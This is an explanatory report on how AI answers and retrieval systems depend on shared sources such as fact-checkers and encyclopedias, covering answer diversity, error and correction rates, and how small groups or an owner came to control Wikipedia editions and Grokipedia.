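Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Without retrieval, the models had an average diversity score of about 940. Giving them passages from the top 20 search results raised this by about 657. The top 40 pages from a plain Google search scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of search pages was less complete than the others.

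This comparison is about what many people would see in total, since hardly anyone reads 40 pages to answer one question. It also includes no models released after 2025, so it cannot show whether the strongest current models have closed the gap.

Smaller models produced more diverse claims than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and so repeat the same statements. Smaller models may also fabricate more claims, each of which would count as distinct.

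The answers also reflected some communities' knowledge more than others'. For eight countries, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The English articles were significantly better represented for five countries, and the local-language articles for none. The requests were in English, so the results don't show what a user writing in Portuguese, for example, would learn about a Brazilian president.

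### A narrow collection or retrieval itself?

Retrieval raised diversity in this study, so looking things up does not in itself make answers more alike. The effect depends on what the system can find. Wright and colleagues compared 13 groups of topics, one for each of 12 countries and one for general subjects, and found that retrieval added more diversity where the search results were more diverse. The correlation was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. With only 13 groups, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 0.9.

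Topics about the United States were among those where retrieval broadened answers most. The researchers ran their searches from the US, which may have brought up fewer documents about other countries. A developer who tests retrieval on American topics could therefore overestimate how much it will broaden answers about Ethiopia.

The study's average gain from retrieval may not apply to a curated source, such as an encyclopedia or an approved archive, because the study did not test one. An archive with a single article on the Maastricht criteria will return that article however a user words the question. Ten assistants that use the archive will draw on the same account, even if their models are very different. But a vetted collection could keep out unreliable pages and still offer a range of claims if it included articles by many authors who reached their conclusions separately.

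A higher diversity score is not always an improvement, because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones. A model that always gives 1989 as the year the Berlin Wall fell has a diversity of 1 on that question, while a model that names ten different years equally often has a diversity of 10 and is wrong at least nine times in ten. Adding the Pravda network's fabricated claims to a collection could also raise its score. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity needs to be considered alongside accuracy and relevance, which they did not measure.

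Diversity is more clearly valuable when a question has several reasonable answers. A user would want models to agree on a drug dose, as long as the dose was right, but other questions turn on terms such as "free speech" and "hate speech", whose meaning people legitimately dispute. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses such terms. If a model gives only one definition, its users may never learn that there are others, and asking a second model won't help if it gives the same one. The paper cites research in which models asked to name prominent figures in various fields converged on the same few names across languages.

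### Does knowledge collapse follow?

Andrew Peterson has argued that AI could cause knowledge collapse, in which people increasingly access human knowledge through a "partial and increasingly narrow subset of views". *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) explains how this could happen. As AI summaries and chatbots become easier to use than alternatives such as libraries, people become less likely to encounter ideas that the systems leave out, even if no one deletes those ideas. If a few models distribute most knowledge, the companies that control them also gain influence over which subjects the public considers important.

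The rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues found is evidence against the simplest version of this argument, that each generation of models offers less than the one before. But the effect of switching to AI also depends on how people looked things up before. If everyone who would have read widely through Google asked GPT-5 instead, the diversity of the claims they saw would fall by at least 16%, even though GPT-5 is more diverse than its predecessors. People who had read only the first result might see more diverse claims than before.

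Much therefore depends on what people stop doing once an AI system can answer their questions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) makes this point in appraising a formal model in which AI replaces human effort without replenishing the shared knowledge that the effort used to produce. The model predicts a collapse of shared knowledge only if people cut back their own efforts enough, and nobody has measured how much they do cut back. It also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge. *Cognitive Commons* considers that assumption increasingly hard to defend, but still accepts that the risk is real and recommends investing in institutions that collect and check human knowledge. A well-run encyclopedia is one of these, so the concern about knowledge collapse is partly an argument for curated sources.

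Similar reasoning appears in Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but it works only while enough people are still learning. As copying spreads, the copied information becomes more outdated, until copiers do no better on average than learners and the population gains nothing from being able to copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could also learn from an AI system that tracked the population's average. The paradox remained unless people could override the AI by learning for themselves when a copied answer failed. For assistants that share a source, the equivalent would be a way to return to the original evidence when an answer turns out wrong.

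### When AI output becomes the source

A shared source becomes harder to correct if AI systems also help write it. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles. Wright and colleagues warn that retrieval could stop adding diversity if model-written text dominates search results and document collections. They recommend limiting how much model-written text a collection contains.

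Limiting how often models retrieve their own writing may be difficult. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which studies the effects of such retrieval, gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them. Software that detects AI-written text will not flag the article, because the journalist wrote it, even though ChatGPT chose the films. A later assistant could then cite the list as an independent human opinion. Journalists who all rely on the same top search results can produce a similar effect without AI, though AI makes such articles far cheaper to produce.

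*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tests whether having several models slows the decline that occurs when models train on model-written text. Hodel and West made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among them. Each copy trained on its share and then generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this output, divided it among the copies again, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They scored the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

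A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but its performance then deteriorated quickly. The group of sixteen started badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the data, but it improved over time. Four models did best on average over all ten rounds, and the best number of models rose as more rounds were included in the average. When the models were larger, the groups of one and two declined more steeply, so the advantage of having more models grew.

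The experiment concerns training rather than retrieval, and its models had at most about 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), a tiny fraction of the number in today's leading systems. Its metric, perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text, not whether the model's claims are true. The result therefore supports the general concern about feeding one system its own output, but it does not show how many encyclopedias or search indexes the world needs.

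Hodel and West also tried replacing 10% of the model-written text with original Wikipedia text in every round. This slowed the decline too, but less than dividing the data among several models did.

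## How often are fact-checkers and reference works wrong, and how fast do they correct themselves?

When many systems share a source, the harm depends on how often the source is wrong and how long each mistake lasts. Measuring either requires knowing the right answer without consulting the source. Researchers who study fact-checkers, the journalists who investigate public claims and publish verdicts on them, have mostly measured how often two fact-checkers agree, which is easier to measure.

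### Two verdicts on the same claim

The largest comparison covers Snopes, which investigates rumours, and PolitiFact, which rates political statements on a scale from True to "Pants on Fire". In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) collected both sites' articles from January 2016 to August 2022 and used software to find claims with similar wording. Of Snopes's 11,639 claims, 749 had a match at PolitiFact, and 521 of those had the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 cases to find out why the ratings differed.

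| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Scam" and "Satire" | 98 |
| The two focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| They checked at different times, so one found "Unproven" and the other "False" | 13 |
| The verdicts conflicted | 1 |

The one conflict was over whether the politician Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. Carson had written that this should happen to "anyone" involved in voter fraud. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

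One conflict in 749 is a very low rate, but it depends on the researchers' judgment of which differences were minor. When they merged the ratings into "real" and "fake" and compared only the labels, 193 claims (26%) differed. An AI assistant that reads the full articles would therefore find far fewer contradictions than one that reads only the labels.

The two organisations also read each other's work. In April 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False, in an article that cited Snopes. PolitiFact reached a firmer verdict in this case, but a fact-checker who starts from another organisation's findings can repeat its mistakes.

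Some agreement is due to chance, because fact-checkers mostly examine claims that turn out to be false. Two people who each called 90% of claims false without reading them would agree 82% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared how PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker rated statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on ambiguous statements, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False". The Washington Stand, a conservative advocacy outlet, reports that the two fact-checkers gave the same rating to 49 of 77 claims (64%), with a kappa of 0.47. These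 figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 31% agreement.

Lim had reported in an earlier draft that 14 of 70 statements received "completely opposite" ratings, and fact-checkers disputed this. Poynter, a journalism institute that owned PolitiFact's parent newspaper, replied that no pair of ratings came from opposite ends of the scale (Poynter, 2017). Lim had divided each scale in two, so Half True and Three Pinocchios counted as opposites even though they were next to each other.

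*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* assessed statements Donald Trump made during his first term as president. The *Post*'s database of Trump's false and misleading claims contained 77% of the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. Where both had graded how bad a falsehood was, they almost always agreed that the statement was false or misleading, but their grades had a correlation of only 0.45. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, only one appeared in the *Post*'s database.

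This design could miss some disagreements. The *Post* left statements it considered true out of its database, so the missing 23% may include some that its staff checked and accepted.

Markowitz and colleagues also tested the verdicts directly. Without consulting any fact-checker, the four researchers each investigated ten statements that both organisations had checked. All four agreed on eight. On each of the other two, one researcher thought the evidence was too ambiguous to call the statement false. Their conclusions supported the published verdicts, but ten statements are too few to estimate an error rate.

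### The choice of what to check

Researchers can compare verdicts only when two organisations have checked the same claim, which is rare. Lim found that both had checked about one statement in ten, and Lee and colleagues found a match for 6.5% of claims. The 77% overlap in the Trump study is unusually high because the *Post* tried to catalogue all of Trump's false claims and recorded 30,573 of them. PolitiFact had checked only about 1% of those. Markowitz and colleagues took 100 of PolitiFact's verdicts on Trump, searched for the same claims elsewhere, and found 21 at FactCheck.org and 8 at Snopes. They found no disagreements about whether a claim was true.

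Claims that two organisations both choose to check may also be easier to judge than most. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided this problem by giving three professional fact-checkers the same 207 articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged. According to The Washington Stand, all three agreed on only 49.3% of them. Three people are less likely to agree than two, and a whole article is harder to rate than a single sentence. Even so, the result suggests that the choice of claims contributes to the high agreement in other studies.

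Fact-checkers can also give a slanted picture through their choice of claims to check, even if every verdict is correct. Diep (2022) examined 440 fact-checks of the 2020 US presidential debates and town halls. Three national newspapers checked Trump's statements more heavily, relative to Joe Biden's, than three independent fact-checking organisations did. The counts don't show whether the newspapers were biased or the independent organisations let too many of Trump's claims pass.

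The economist David Friedman argues in *Checking the Fact Checkers* that bias also enters when a fact-checker decides what a statement means. For example, PunditFact, a sister project of PolitiFact, gave a "mostly true" rating to a claim that everyone who wanted Barack Obama impeached was white, older and on the far right. But the poll PunditFact cited showed that about 17% of non-white people also wanted him impeached. Friedman thinks the rating was right only for a weaker claim, that white, older and far-right people were more likely to want impeachment.

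Friedman accepts that most fact-checks are accurate, and finds bias mainly in the rare ones on politically divisive subjects. Because he chose his examples himself, they show that such errors happen but not how often. If he is right, studies that measure agreement between fact-checkers will miss the bias whenever both organisations lean the same way. Companies that rate whole news sites also tend to give similar scores, and their agreement could hide a shared bias in the same way.

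Fact-checkers have limited time and put prominent claims first, so an assistant that relies on them will find no verdict on most claims. It should not treat a missing verdict as a sign that a claim is true.

### A verdict that followed the experts

In September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the virus behind COVID-19 was "a man-made virus created in the lab". The next day, PolitiFact's *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (Funke, 2020) rated this claim Pants on Fire. Funke cited a March 2020 paper in which researchers concluded from the virus's genome that nobody had purposefully manipulated it. He also quoted the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthony Fauci, then a leading US health official. The article stated that the virus's genetic structure "rules out laboratory manipulation".

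PolitiFact withdrew the verdict eight months later, on May 17, 2021. It explained in a notice that its sources had included researchers who asserted that manipulation was impossible, and that this assertion was "now more widely disputed". By then it considered Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute".

Comparing PolitiFact with other fact-checkers would probably not have exposed the problem, because they would have consulted the same experts. The health authorities' statements were not clearly independent of the genetic research either. Friedman objects that virologists and their funders had a stake in the answer, and Hardwig accepted such a stake as a reason for laypeople to refuse to defer. However, a journalist with no training in virology could hardly have assessed the genome alone.

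A laboratory can accidentally release a natural virus, so whether the virus escaped from a laboratory is a separate question from whether anyone engineered it. Funke acknowledged that the evidence did not rule out an accidental leak. Friedman's main argument for a leak is that the outbreak began in Wuhan, which had one of the few laboratories doing this kind of research on bat viruses. That argument gives much less support to Yan's claim that China created the virus and released it on purpose.

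Nobody has established where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from. An advisory group of 27 experts found that the weight of the available evidence suggests it spread to people from animals (WHO, 2025). WHO's director-general said that a laboratory leak also had to remain a possibility. China had not shared the early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan or information about laboratory safety that WHO had requested. Health Policy Watch reported that the group considered deliberate manipulation "largely unsupported". In *COVID's origins* (Nature, 2026), 23 of the group's members wrote that they could not be certain without more data.

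Some parts of the US government favour a laboratory origin for COVID-19. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA now considered it more likely than a natural one, though the agency had "low confidence" in this conclusion and did not base it on new intelligence. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. A declassified 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, found that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the capabilities that a laboratory origin would have required. According to the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, the assessment did not conclude that a leak had occurred.

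PolitiFact's original verdict may therefore still turn out to be right, but PolitiFact was wrong to call an open question settled. An audit that marks every verdict as right or wrong would miss this kind of error. An assistant that deferred to PolitiFact in 2020 would have repeated its certainty.

### Errors and hoaxes in encyclopedias

The journal *Nature* sent scientists pairs of articles on subjects in their fields, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. The journalist Jim Giles reported the results in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005). In 42 pairs, the reviewers found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article compared with three. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

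In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Britannica demanded that *Nature* retract its comparison of Britannica with Wikipedia. Britannica's editors complained that *Nature* had used some text from other Britannica publications, had sent reviewers only parts of some articles and then counted omissions, and had not verified the errors the reviewers reported. They also pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more errors, which they did not consider close. *Nature* refused, arguing that its reviewers could not have favoured either encyclopedia because they did not know which one they were reading.

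That reply answers a charge of bias, but not the complaint about unverified errors. If 60 of the errors counted in each encyclopedia were not real errors, the totals would be 102 and 63, and Wikipedia would have 62% more errors instead of 32% more. The comparison covered only science articles, so it does not show how accurate the two were on politics or biography.

*Accuracy and completeness of drug information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring and colleagues, 2014) compared articles on 100 drugs with standard pharmacology textbooks. Wikipedia's information agreed with the textbooks 99.7% of the time but covered only 84% of what they contained. As in the medical experiments with AI, the researchers measured accuracy only as agreement with another reference. An assistant that reads only an encyclopedia may also miss a side effect that the article leaves out.

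Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, which helps people both plant errors and remove them. By late January 2006, volunteers had corrected the Wikipedia errors on *Nature*'s list. Hoaxes are harder to correct because nobody provides a list of them. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied hoax articles that Wikipedia's editors had eventually caught. Editors flagged about 90% of them within an hour of first reviewing them, but about 1% lasted more than a year. Some of those attracted many links from other websites. The true share of long-lived hoaxes is probably higher, since the researchers could not count any that editors had yet to discover.

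These few hoaxes matter most for an AI system that works from a saved copy of Wikipedia. Suppose that out of 1,000 hoaxes, 900 last one hour and 10 last one year. The hour-long hoaxes are online for a total of 900 hours, and the year-long ones for 87,600. A copy saved at a random moment will therefore contain, on average, about 97 times as many year-long hoaxes as hour-long ones.

One Wikipedia hoax described the "Bicholim conflict", an invented seventeenth-century war between Portuguese India and the Maratha Empire. The article stayed up from 2007 until the end of 2012, and for most of that time Wikipedia listed it as a "good article", a label that editors award after a review. A developer who used only "good articles" to avoid errors would have included it.

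An encyclopedia can also stop accepting corrections altogether, as Grokipedia did when it halted edits.

### When medicine changes its mind

A reference work that accurately reports expert opinion will still be wrong when the experts are wrong. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established medical practice. In 146 (40%), the practice was no better than doing without it or using an older or lesser treatment, and in 138 (38%) it held up. The other results were inconclusive.

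The review *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* gives the example of drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors gave patients after heart attacks until research showed that the treatment was ineffective or harmful. A clinical reference that recommended the drugs before that research would have matched accepted practice.

Later reviews found lower rates of reversal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* covered *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal*, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered cancer journals. Both report reversals as a share of all randomised trials, including trials of new treatments, but the table gives them as a share of tests of established practices.

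| Journals and period | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal*, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These figures don't measure the share of all medical practice that is wrong, because researchers are more likely to retest a treatment they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The later reviews also excluded reversals that a systematic review of other studies had refuted, but systematic reviews had confirmed only 53% of the 396 reversals left in the general journals. The rest had inconclusive reviews or none.

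Curators who change a recommendation after every negative trial will sometimes drop a treatment that works, but if they wait for a systematic review, they will keep recommending some ineffective treatments in the meantime. People with an interest in a treatment can add to the delay. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, warn that supporters of an entrenched practice may distort the evidence against it.

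### How a correction reaches an AI answer

An assistant that defers to a single curated source can't pass on a regulator's new drug safety warning until the curator notices it and updates the source. Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger (2014), in *Drug Safety in the Digital Age*, measured how quickly Wikipedia added warnings that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2011 and 2012. Editors updated 41% of the relevant articles within two weeks and another 23% after that. The remaining 36% still lacked the warning more than a year later.

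When a fact-checker or reference work corrects an entry, copies elsewhere can remain wrong. After PolitiFact published its verdict on Yan's claim, Facebook labelled the interview as false, and a fact-checking chatbot on WhatsApp offered the article to its users. When PolitiFact later withdrew the verdict, the operators of each service had to learn of this and act on it separately. Books, translations and other websites that have repeated a claim may never be corrected.

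The index of a RAG system is another copy of the source that has to be corrected. When a document changes, the developer has to fetch the new version, compute new vectors and delete the old ones. If the old vectors remain, the system may retrieve either version, because a similarity score does not favour newer text. An outdated copy can cause harm, as the tests on officeholders and on revised medical recommendations showed.

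A system can also lose a correction when it splits a document into chunks. PolitiFact kept the original article online for transparency, with its notice at the top and the Pants on Fire ruling at the bottom. An index may store the notice and the ruling as separate chunks, so a search for whether the virus was man-made could return only the ruling. The developer can prevent this by attaching the notice to every chunk of the article.

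Searching the live web avoids the developer's own index, but the search engine has an index too, and can show an old version of a page until it revisits that page. An approved list of publishers does not solve this, because the outdated version comes from an approved address. A reader who clicks on the citation may then find a corrected page that contradicts the answer.

The oldest copy of an error may be in the model itself, which learned from text collected before the correction. *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall et al., 2025) tested a small version of GPT-4o on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. The model assessed each paper 30 times, and none of its 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or the concerns. That model has since been superseded, and it had no search tool to look for notices. Deference helps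 here, because a model that trusts a retrieved document over its memory will accept the correction once the document contains it.

The delays at each stage add up. If a share r of a source's answers changes each year, the share of outdated answers at any moment is roughly

outdated share ≈ r × (d₁ + d₂ + …)

where each d is the average delay at one stage, in years. Suppose 5% of answers change each year, the curator takes three months to update the source, and the developer rebuilds the index every six months. A correction then waits an average of three months for the next rebuild, so the total delay is half a year and about 2.5% of answers are out of date. Rebuilding the index every month would cut this to about 1.5%. Most of what remains comes from the curator's own delay, which the developer cannot shorten.

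## How do encyclopedias fall under the control of a small group or an owner?

A curator's delays do more harm when the people running the source do not want it corrected. On Croatian Wikipedia, a few volunteers gained enough power over the others to block corrections for about a decade. Elon Musk's company xAI has had that power over Grokipedia since it launched the site.

### How Wikipedia's editors settle what an article contains

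Wikipedia's verifiability rule lets volunteers include only what a reliable published source already supports. They are not supposed to establish for themselves whether a claim is true. A second rule, neutral point of view, requires them to present the significant views on a subject in proportion to their support in those sources. Co-founder Jimmy Wales explains the weighting with the example that a peer-reviewed medical paper counts for more than a claim in a tabloid newspaper (Wilmot, *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, 2026).

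Both rules depend on which sources count as reliable. In 2018, editors of the English edition began a list of the sources they argued about most often. They discuss each source in public and place it in one of five categories, from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) counted only 880 domains on the list and noted that editors do not enforce it strictly. About one in five of the Wikipedia articles they examined cited a "generally unreliable" source.

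Wikipedia's rating of a source can vary with the subject or the date. Editors consider the technology site CNET generally reliable up to October 2020, when a new owner took over, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. An assistant that defers to Wikipedia also relies on the editors who make these judgments.

Wikipedia editors who disagree about an article can undo each other's changes or argue on its public talk page. Administrators, whom other editors choose, can block accounts and lock pages. English Wikipedia also has an Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that makes binding rulings on editors' conduct. The site keeps old versions of each article and a record of who changed what, so anyone can trace how a sentence got there.

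Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions largely govern themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts them, has some central powers, but *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes this layer of governance as "incredibly thin". Each community writes its own policies and chooses its own administrators, so protection against capture varies. In 2022 an EU unit that tracks disinformation reported that the Russian, Arabic and Spanish editions, among others, cited pro-Russian sites that English Wikipedia had blacklisted.

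### The dispute over "Gaza genocide"

In November 2025, English Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide" opened by defining its subject as Israel's ongoing, intentional and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people in the Gaza Strip. Editors had stated this as fact, without attributing it to anyone. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told CNN that the article was one of the worst he had seen in a long time.

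The day before the interview, Wales suggested on the talk page that the article be changed to say that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected" Israel's actions as genocide. According to NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025), he called the matter "non-negotiable", but added that he was speaking for himself, not for the Foundation.

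The other editors argued with Wales. One told him, "show your homework", and added that he was "just an editor". Wilmot explains that Wales has no special editorial privileges, so he could not overrule them. Many were angry because they had already spent a lot of time weighing the evidence.

Both sides appealed to neutrality. Wales told GZERO Media (2025) that Wikipedia should report that some people call Israel's actions genocide and others don't, and should take a side only if the community is nearly unanimous. That standard would let a determined minority stop Wikipedia from stating a well-supported conclusion as fact, but a lower one makes it easier for a majority of editors to present a contested conclusion as settled. It also matters whose disagreement counts, since a government accused of a crime, or allied with the accused, has reasons to deny it that a historian may not have.

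This argument was public, but few people could act on it. The article was still closed to edits in mid-December, six weeks after Wales's post. Taking part could also be unpleasant. One editor described an atmosphere of "major fear" to Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that two House Republicans were trying to identify anonymous editors who had written critically about Israel.

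Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) pointed out that chatbots get much of their information from Wikipedia, which helps turn its statements into established facts. A RAG system that indexes only the articles will retrieve the disputed sentence without the talk page, so the user may never learn that Wikipedia's co-founder and its editors disagreed about the answer.

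### Is the encyclopedia politically slanted?

Musk, Republican lawmakers and Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger accuse the site of a left-wing bias. Editors' ratings of news sources are some evidence for this. By 2024, editors had rated Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science. They have also blacklisted the right-wing site Breitbart News, but they consider the left-wing magazine *The Nation* and the liberal news channel MS NOW generally reliable.

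But editors also give low ratings to left-wing sites such as Daily Kos and Occupy Democrats, and high ratings to the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph*, whose opinion pages are conservative. An uneven pattern would not prove bias either, because the outlets may differ in accuracy. When editors downgraded Fox News in 2020, their reasons included its coverage of COVID-19 and its false reports that non-Muslims could not enter certain areas of British cities.

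Another complaint concerns mistakes by highly rated outlets. Levine (2026), in *Wikipedia Is Keeping Alive the New York Times's Bizarre Dog Rape Story*, accuses editors of treating a *New York Times* report about abuse by Israeli troops as settled fact and repeatedly deleting criticism of it as "not reliable". Levine, who writes for the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, considers the report largely discredited. Whether or not he is right, editors who follow the ratings will leave out a correct challenge to a high-rated outlet if only low-rated outlets make it.

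The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, argues in *Damage Done* (October 2026) that banning biased editors has not solved the problem because their past edits remain unreviewed. The ADL has a stake in this dispute, because in June 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia downgraded it to "generally unreliable" on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, though not on other subjects such as American extremism. Its argument is still plausible, since a ban prevents new edits but leaves the old ones in place until somebody finds and checks them.

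### How administrators took over Croatian Wikipedia

Critics of English Wikipedia can at least argue with its editors. On Croatian Wikipedia, the administrators expelled people who argued with them.

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, and a single Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia existed before the three languages had separate editions. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper *The Signpost*, summarises the Foundation's later report on what went wrong. The split let editors sort themselves by political outlook. The new Croatian edition then had too few editors, with too little variety in their views, for the usual consensus process to work well.

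A group of nationalist administrators, led by a user called Kubura, took advantage of this. Editors began complaining around 2007, and the press was covering the story by 2010. Kharazian and colleagues date the takeover to at least 2011. When other editors tried to correct the group's articles, its members undid the changes and then blocked or banned the editors, which left fewer opponents for the next dispute. Kubura also ran sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person uses to pose as several people, which could make the group's support look wider than it was.

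Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac shows how the group used its power. Jasenovac was the third-largest concentration camp in Europe during the Second World War. The Ustaše, a Croatian fascist movement, ran it while governing a puppet state of Nazi Germany. They massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents, and parts of the Croatian far right still glorify them. From 2017 to 2020, Croatian Wikipedia called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp", whereas the English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a concentration and extermination camp.

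The Croatian article included historians' estimates of how many people died at Jasenovac, but gave them the same weight as far lower figures from known deniers of the Holocaust and of the crimes at the camp. Reporting what each side believes, as Wales proposed for Gaza, is therefore not enough to make an article neutral. Editors also have to judge how well the evidence supports each side, as Wales accepts when he ranks a medical paper above a tabloid.

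An assistant restricted to Croatian Wikipedia could have called Jasenovac a labour camp and cited its source accurately. If it had also read another large edition, it would have immediately found that the two contradicted each other.

Opponents asked for help from volunteers on other editions, and a public discussion of the administrators' conduct began in 2013. In a 2018 article about how Croatian Wikipedia had made a concentration camp "disappear", the news site Balkan Insight cited Croatian historians who considered the encyclopedia unreliable. Volunteers from across Wikipedia banned Kubura from all its projects in November 2020, and by then many other administrators had lost their positions too. Editors who had left began to return and rewrite the articles.

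The Foundation published its report the following June. The report's anonymous author, an outside expert, recommended that the Croatian community keep rebuilding its own institutions, choose its administrators jointly with the related editions, and consider merging with those editions. The author warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. The Foundation's head of trust and safety admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risks of dividing one language community among several Wikipedias.

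The public record helped opponents document the abuse but did not give them the power to stop it. Seven years passed between the 2013 discussion and Kubura's ban.

### Why Croatian Wikipedia and not Serbian?

The split cannot be the whole explanation, because Serbian and Bosnian Wikipedia came out of it too. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of the Croatian and Serbian communities, as well as people who work across editions, to find out what made the difference. Serbian Wikipedia was about the same age, had a similar culture and faced similar threats, but it seemed to have largely avoided capture. The researchers propose that three conditions together left Croatian Wikipedia vulnerable:

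- People saw the encyclopedia as a valuable target.
- In its early years, its administration was not very open to newcomers.
- Its members preferred to run things through personal relationships and informal arrangements instead of formal rules.

The first condition probably explains little of the difference between the two editions. About four million devices visited each edition in an average month, so both were worth controlling. The other two conditions make it easier for a small group to keep power. If existing administrators control who joins them, they can choose allies, and without formal procedures, their opponents have nothing to appeal to.

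The risk extends beyond Croatia. Kharazian and colleagues cite research by Shaw and Hill, who found that most online projects of this kind become oligarchies as their first leaders consolidate power. English Wikipedia has a far larger community, but its number of active administrators has been falling and reached a record low of 411 in spring 2026.

The three conditions are a hypothesis. The researchers derived them from interviews about the same editions whose histories they wanted to explain, and with only two main cases, other differences could matter. For example, Serbian Wikipedia averaged 318 active editors a month from 2016, compared with 181 on the Croatian edition, and a larger community is harder for a few people to dominate, whatever its rules.

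An early version of Serbian Wikipedia's article on Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army massacred Bosniaks in 1995, played down the killings before editors began fighting over the article. The Foundation's 2021 report also described the edition as susceptible to nationalist bias. But biased articles don't by themselves mean that an edition has been captured, because its editors may still be free to correct them.

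### The Serbian bans of 2026

On March 30, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia users, including administrators, from all its projects. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* reports that three more administrators then gave up their powers voluntarily. Serbian Wikipedia has more than 704,000 articles and only about ten active administrators, so it lost a large share of the people running it.

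Two Serbian magazines had already investigated the edition. In 2024, *Vreme* highlighted articles on the Yugoslav wars that seemed influenced by nationalist rhetoric. In 2025, *Radar* reported that articles on Serbia's anti-corruption protests used language matching the government's account. If the banned users acted together to shape these articles, Serbian Wikipedia was less resistant to capture than the 2023 comparison suggested, and open administration and formal rules may only delay capture.

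But the evidence for such a group is weak. An experienced Serbian editor told *The Signpost* that the six had no apparent connection. They seemed to include supporters and opponents of the government, as well as people whose editing was fairly apolitical. The Foundation gave no public reasons for the bans, and a board member of Wikimedia Serbia said his organisation had no information about the decision. The bans show that the Foundation saw serious problems with these users, but not that anyone had captured the encyclopedia. They therefore weaken the contrast between the two editions without refuting the explanation for it.

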